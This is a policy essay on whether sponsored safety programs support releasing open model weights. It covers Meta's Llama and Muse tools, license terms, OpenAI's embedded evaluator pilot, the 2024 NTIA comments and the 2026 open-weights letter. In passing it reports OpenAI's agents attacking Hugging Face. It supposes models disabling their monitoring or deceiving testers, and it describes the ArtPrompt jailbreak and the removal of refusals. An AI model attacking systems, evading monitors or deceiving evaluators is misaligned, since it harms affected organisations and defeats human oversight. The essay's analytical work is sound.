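Meta built its safety tools and grants around Llama, but its newest models belong to a different family, Muse. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and a year later Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a PC with a single consumer graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. For about four months in 2026, outsiders could not download Meta's newest model, and the release of Llama's weights gave them no right to it.

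The change affected some of Llama's tools more than others. Llama Guard needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a business can use it to screen Muse's replies, and a researcher can run CyberSecEval's questions on Muse. But researchers can't use the sparse autoencoders that He et al. trained for Llama 3.1 to study Muse's internals, because each set fits only one model's activations.

It is unclear how much work Meta still does on the older tools. Meta seems to have released no newer Llama Guard and held no round of Llama grants in 2026, and it does not appear to have said whether the people who built the safety tools still maintain them. Researchers could protest the closure of CrowdTangle because it was public. But a program can also fade because its sponsor has moved on to another model, and then there may be no announcement to object to.

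### What the licenses allow

Muse Glimmer, Inkling and gpt-oss all use the Apache 2.0 license. It lets people use, change and share the model for any purpose, and the developer can't revoke the permission from someone who follows the terms, which are mostly about keeping the copyright notices and marking changed files. A researcher can therefore remove the model's refusals, train it on harmful examples or publish an unflattering comparison with a rival without telling the developer.

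Some older licenses are stricter. Llama 4's acceptable-use policy forbids circumventing or removing the model's safety measures. Read literally, this ban would cover some ordinary safety research, such as removing a model's refusal direction. Meta can end the license of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. In its Gemma 3 terms, Google reserves the right to restrict uses it believes break its rules.

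Neither company can switch off a private copy. To stop the research, a company would have to find out about it and then take legal action. Even if that is unlikely, a cautious university lawyer could still advise a researcher to use gpt-oss.

Even a permissive license doesn't give researchers the right to test a model's hacking ability on a company that hasn't agreed to it, and it doesn't override the rules of a rented service such as Tinker. Researchers also have good reason to take legal threats seriously. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Elon Musk's side sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the center used data collected from X to report a rise in hate speech.

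Many companies promise not to sue people who look for security holes in good faith and follow the company's reporting rules. This promise, called a safe harbor, usually covers the company's own websites and products. It is unclear whether any developer has made one that plainly covers safety research on downloaded weights. Someone testing an Apache-licensed model needs it less, because the license already permits the work. It would help more with models like Llama 4, or with closed models that people can test only through an account.

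### Access by appointment at OpenAI

OpenAI's strongest models are closed, so outsiders need the company's permission to look inside them. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that would work on the company's premises.

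Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access on the grounds that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger may depend on whether anyone is monitoring the model and how they respond. Downloaded weights are also a finished model, so testing them has the same limits. If an early version of a model had tried to disable its monitoring and the developer had trained it to stop, someone with only the final weights might find no trace of this.

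OpenAI's terms vary between the four organizations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, can read the models' unedited reasoning, a selection of OpenAI's internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

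Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an internal model deceived testers in 12% of cases and a released model did so in 1%, the public would see only the 1% figure, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive both. However, Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, which would have been useful to readers of the Facebook studies.

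Apollo Research has six people and four months for its pilot, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff, such as an engineer mentioning that a monitor was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

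METR has more control over its questions. It can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire seems the least independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

Critics said the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards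 for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Transluce itself states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so the evidence for a gap between the promise and the pilot does not come only from critics. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported. The dispute may be about a first stage that will later expand, but OpenAI decides whether to expand it.

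| Decision | Assessors inside OpenAI | Outsiders with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | Anyone |
| How long the work lasts | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | As long as they like |
| Which methods to use | Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests | Any that the license and their hardware allow |
| Seeing earlier versions and training records | OpenAI provides a selection | Only what the developer has published |
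| Talking to the developer's staff | Apollo can talk to approved employees | No right to do so |
| Publishing | OpenAI can request redactions | No approval needed, unless a grant or contract requires it |

Each group can therefore find problems the other would miss. An outsider can spend a year trying to break gpt-oss and publish everything, but can't see how OpenAI trained it. Transluce can read training transcripts that no outsider has seen, but it has six weeks and must let OpenAI read its report first.

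A developer can reduce its own researchers' advantage over outsiders by publishing more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo's training data and many intermediate versions of the model, so anyone can study how a behavior developed during training. Such releases still wouldn't show outsiders what a company's staff do when an internal model misbehaves.

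## Do these programs support the case for allowing open weights?

Sponsored programs somewhat support the case for open weights, mainly by showing that outsiders can find flaws in models they have downloaded. They are much weaker evidence that anyone fixes those flaws. Meta cited its programs in 2024, when the US government was considering whether to restrict open-weight models. The argument about outside scrutiny came up again in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban Chinese models.

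### Meta's evidence in 2024

In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. In a 48-page reply that March, Meta urged the government to keep restrictions to a minimum. Meta cited its safety tools, red teaming and outside researchers at several points to support different arguments.

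| Evidence | Where Meta used it | What Meta wanted to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Introduction | Meta releases models responsibly |
| Bug reports that led to Purple Llama and better models | Answer on the risks of open weights | Outside scrutiny leads to improvements |
| Llama Impact Grants | Section on competition and innovation | Open models benefit society |
| Outside tests of BlenderBot 2 and Llama 2 | Section on security | Outsiders find flaws, which helps developers fix them |
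| Red teaming by more than 350 people, and a public event at DEF CON | Answer on evaluations | Meta tests its models seriously |
| CyberSecEval and Llama Guard | Answer on evaluations | Meta helps other developers make their models safer |
| Purple Llama | Answer on regaining control of released weights | Meta can respond to risks found after a release |

Only the BlenderBot example follows a particular flaw from discovery to repair. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot, into remembering misinformation, and Meta said their work had made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. But Meta made the repair in a new model, which left copies of the old one unchanged.

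The Llama 2 example was ArtPrompt, a jailbreak that hides forbidden words in pictures made of keyboard characters. It also worked on closed models, so it is weak evidence that outsiders need the weights to find flaws. Meta had not fixed the problem and said only that it was noting the results for future benchmarks.

Meta also wrote that it had tracked "dozens" of suggested improvements, feature requests and bugs since releasing Llama 2. It did not say how many of these concerned safety, so readers can't tell whether outsiders had found dangerous flaws or only minor software errors.

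Most of the red teaming was not outside scrutiny, because the 350 people involved were Meta's employees, contractors and vendors. More than 2,500 outsiders took part in the 2023 DEF CON event, but they also tested closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without those companies publishing the weights.

Meta acknowledged the main weakness in its argument, which is that a developer can't send a patch to copies of an open-weight model. It replied that attackers who find a flaw in a closed model are unlikely to report it. That is probably true, but they have no more reason to report flaws in open models.

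The software precedents Meta cited were also mixed evidence for openness. Meta credited the open-source community with finding and fixing the Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown security flaws. But Heartbleed had been in public code for about two years before anyone reported it, and Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors, whose designs were mostly secret.

Meta promoted outside scrutiny but opposed two measures that could have strengthened it. It argued that forcing developers to give third parties their training data would endanger privacy, and that it was too early for the government to require particular safety benchmarks. However, it asked for more funding for the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and tested several Chinese open-weight models.

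### What NTIA concluded

NTIA based the findings of *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) largely on 332 comments and two public events. The agency concluded that the evidence was not good enough to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be.

NTIA's summary of its reasons does not mention Purple Llama or any other sponsored program. The agency recommended that the government gather its own evidence by supporting outside research, tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones and, if appropriate, compelling audits. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to some models. Meta got the outcome it wanted for now, but NTIA made no official finding that outside scrutiny makes open models safe.

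NTIA also pointed out that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after a developer had built or released a model that poses it. This is a problem for every program that starts after the weights are public. OpenAI opened its contest on the day it released gpt-oss, so the entries could influence its next release but not that one.

The size of the models also matters. NTIA was considering models with at least tens of billions of parameters and excluded those with fewer than 10 billion. The first Gemma Scope fully covered only Gemma models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so most of what outsiders learned with it came from models too small to fall under the policy NTIA was considering. A flaw in a small model may also exist in a larger one, but that has to be checked in the larger model.

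### The July 2026 letter

The dispute resumed after the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the best US models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that the administration might ban leading Chinese models. The Decoder, summarizing New York Times reporting, said senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

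Four days after the Axios report, 25 companies and organizations published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while open ones let a broad community find vulnerabilities, build safeguards and improve the models.

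This is the many-eyes argument again, and the signatories support it only with a general comparison to open-source software. They don't mention Purple Llama, which Meta had cited in 2024, or give an example of a flaw that outsiders found in an open-weight model.

The number of organizations that signed had grown to more than 270 by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a web page that hosts the letter. They include Google, Meta and OpenAI, which sponsored three of the four main programs.

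OpenAI signed the letter after its launch but within about a day, probably on Friday, July 24, or very early on Saturday, California time. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported on Friday that OpenAI and Google were not among the original 25 signatories. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* dates both signings to Saturday, but Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined Friday, already counted OpenAI among 32 signatories. Xinhua posted the article at 5:03 p.m. on Saturday, which was just after 2 a.m. in San Francisco if the time is Beijing's. Google seems to have joined later than OpenAI, since TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* still described Google as missing after OpenAI had signed.

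The number of signatories shows how much support the letter had in the industry, but it is not evidence that outsiders find and fix flaws. Many signatories also had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that companies such as Replit can build products on them more cheaply. Developers of closed models, by contrast, stand to gain from tougher scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted two days before the letter came out. These interests are at least easy to see, unlike the undisclosed company ties behind the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy.

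The Decoder reported that the administration backed off after the industry protested. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which is different from downloading a model.

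New Chinese weights could also become harder to get. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China was considering export restrictions that would cover them.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout. In Anthropic's July 27 reply, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never supported a ban on open-weight models, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer from attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

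Amodei rejected two of the letter's claims about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had made a weaker claim, that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they gave no evidence for it.

In his example, from biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Outside scrutiny does little about this kind of danger, because even if many laboratories confirmed that a model gives such help, every existing copy would still give it.

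Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought the tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer. His company sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in this debate too, but the tests he proposed would also apply to its models.

Thinking Machines is not on Microsoft's list, even though it published the weights of Inkling the same month. Its absence doesn't mean that it disagreed with the letter. The company's grant program treats some of the disputed points as open research questions, such as how much new harm a modified model could do and whether safeguards can survive further training.

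### Which programs depend on open weights?

Some sponsored programs would work just as well with closed models, so they can't count as benefits of publishing weights. Llama Guard and CyberSecEval, for example, don't need a model's weights, so although they are good evidence that Meta shares safety tools, they are poor evidence that open weights are safer.

Gemma Scope depends on open weights, because researchers need Gemma's activations to use it. It helps with finding the flaw, the third of the five links in the many-eyes argument. But some of the most useful results didn't require Google's tools. The Bank of England researchers who found hidden racial bias in Gemma used a simple average of its activations, which anyone with the weights can calculate, so their study is better evidence for publishing weights than for publishing sparse autoencoders.

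OpenAI's contest supports three links in the argument, since it got hundreds of people to look for flaws, find them and report them. It is the best evidence that a developer can quickly attract outside attention to an open model. A company could run a similar contest for a closed model, but entrants couldn't study the weights.

Grants should help qualified people look for flaws in open-weight models, but there is little evidence yet that they do. None of the 25 Llama awards from 2024 and 2025 clearly paid for that work, and Thinking Machines has not named its first recipients. Meta was therefore right, in its submission to NTIA, to cite its grants as evidence of social benefits and not of safety.

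None of these programs ensures that people repair their copies, the fifth link.

### Finding more flaws but repairing fewer copies

Open weights could help outsiders find more flaws and still leave users no safer, because fewer users get the fixes. Suppose a company could release a model with 100 equally harmful flaws as either open or closed. Outsiders find 30 flaws in the closed version, and the company repairs them for everyone. In the open version they find 60, and the company publishes corrected weights, but some people keep using the old weights.

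| Version | Flaws found and corrected | Share of use on the corrected version | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| Open, most users update | 60 | 80% | 48% |
| Open, half update | 60 | 50% | 30% |
| Open, few update | 60 | 10% | 6% |

The open version comes out ahead only if:

flaws corrected in the open version × share of use that moves to the correction > flaws corrected in the closed version

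If half of usage moves to the corrected weights, outsiders must find twice as many flaws in the open version to match the closed one, and four times as many if only a quarter moves.

The share will probably vary with the type of flaw. A hospital whose chatbot gives wrong doses has good reason to install a correction, so the second row might apply. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old weights, so that case is closer to the last row. The many-eyes argument is therefore stronger for accidents than for misuse, and Amodei's biology example concerns misuse.

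The calculation also assumes that the developer publishes a correction. OpenAI does not appear to have done this for the flaws that contest entrants found in gpt-oss, so the share is zero for now. But the calculation leaves out benefits to other models. A discovery in gpt-oss could help OpenAI protect GPT-5, and what researchers learn from an open model can apply to many closed ones.

### What outsiders can learn only with the weights

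These wider benefits are the best argument for open weights, and they don't depend on anyone repairing a copy. For example, Ye and Cui, who won a prize in OpenAI's contest, needed the activations of gpt-oss-20b to explain an attack that also worked on OpenAI's commercial models. A developer that knows the cause of a flaw is more likely to remove it than one that can only block the prompts people report.

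Much of the strongest evidence comes from work that developers didn't sponsor, such as research on refusals and emergent misalignment and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. The case for open weights would therefore still hold if every sponsored program closed, although some of this research would become slower or more expensive.

These examples are also more relevant to the 2026 dispute than the sponsored programs are. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek do not appear to have sponsored outside scrutiny of their current models, so a successful contest for an OpenAI model is little evidence that anyone has examined theirs. The government evaluations did test these companies' models, at least for hacking and some safeguards.

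Supporters of open weights have another good example, but it shows a different benefit, which is that an open model can help protect a computer system. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model in its defense because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The example doesn't show that outsiders had made the model itself safer.

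### What an invitation leaves out

Critics can accept all of this research and still object to using sponsored programs as policy evidence. A company can announce a tool, a prize or a grant on the day it releases a model, before anyone outside the company has found anything. If a government counts the announced program as a safeguard, the company gets credit for scrutiny that may never happen and has less reason to report the results.

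Critics can also argue that many of the benefits don't require giving the weights to everyone. NTIA described releases in which only vetted researchers get the weights. Meta told NTIA that it had limited access to Audiobox, its audio model, to a small group because people might use it to impersonate voices. Vetted researchers could run many of the same experiments on activations, and attackers wouldn't get a permanent copy.

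The weakness of this alternative is that someone has to choose the researchers. OpenAI's outside assessors have limited time, and OpenAI decides what to show them. Under such a system, the pharmacist in Kenya might never get access, and a company could turn away its harshest critics. Letting an independent body choose the researchers would answer part of this objection, but that body would still have to decide which of thousands of applicants to trust.

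For models with few dangerous abilities, the benefits of letting anyone investigate seem to outweigh the developer's loss of control. The balance changes if a model could help someone cause mass deaths, because outsiders who discover the danger can't undo the release.

### Bans and tests are different policies

The evidence about outside scrutiny is a better argument against a ban than against mandatory testing. If the US had stopped cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers, university researchers might have struggled to run the largest Chinese models, while criminals and foreign governments could have kept using their copies. The US would have lost some of its ability to find flaws in models that other people were still using.

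Testing before release would still allow outside scrutiny, because a developer could publish the weights after passing the tests and outsiders could then look for whatever the testers had missed. Tests could delay a release, or prevent it if the model failed, and a small developer might struggle to pay for them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was concerned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. That concern is a reason to exempt weaker models or pay for the tests with public money, but it doesn't show that scrutiny after a release can replace testing before it.

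The letter's signatories also asked the government to give researchers more computing power and invest in shared evaluation tools. Such public support could do much of what sponsored programs do without letting developers choose the topics or recipients.

A sponsor that wants to use its program as evidence for allowing open weights could publish more detailed records. Meta could have told NTIA how many of its "dozens" of reports described safety flaws, how many it confirmed and how long the corrections took. Hosting sites could also publish separate download counts for the original and corrected weights. These counts would miss private copies and wouldn't show who had stopped using the old version, but they would give policymakers a first estimate of how many people had obtained the correction.
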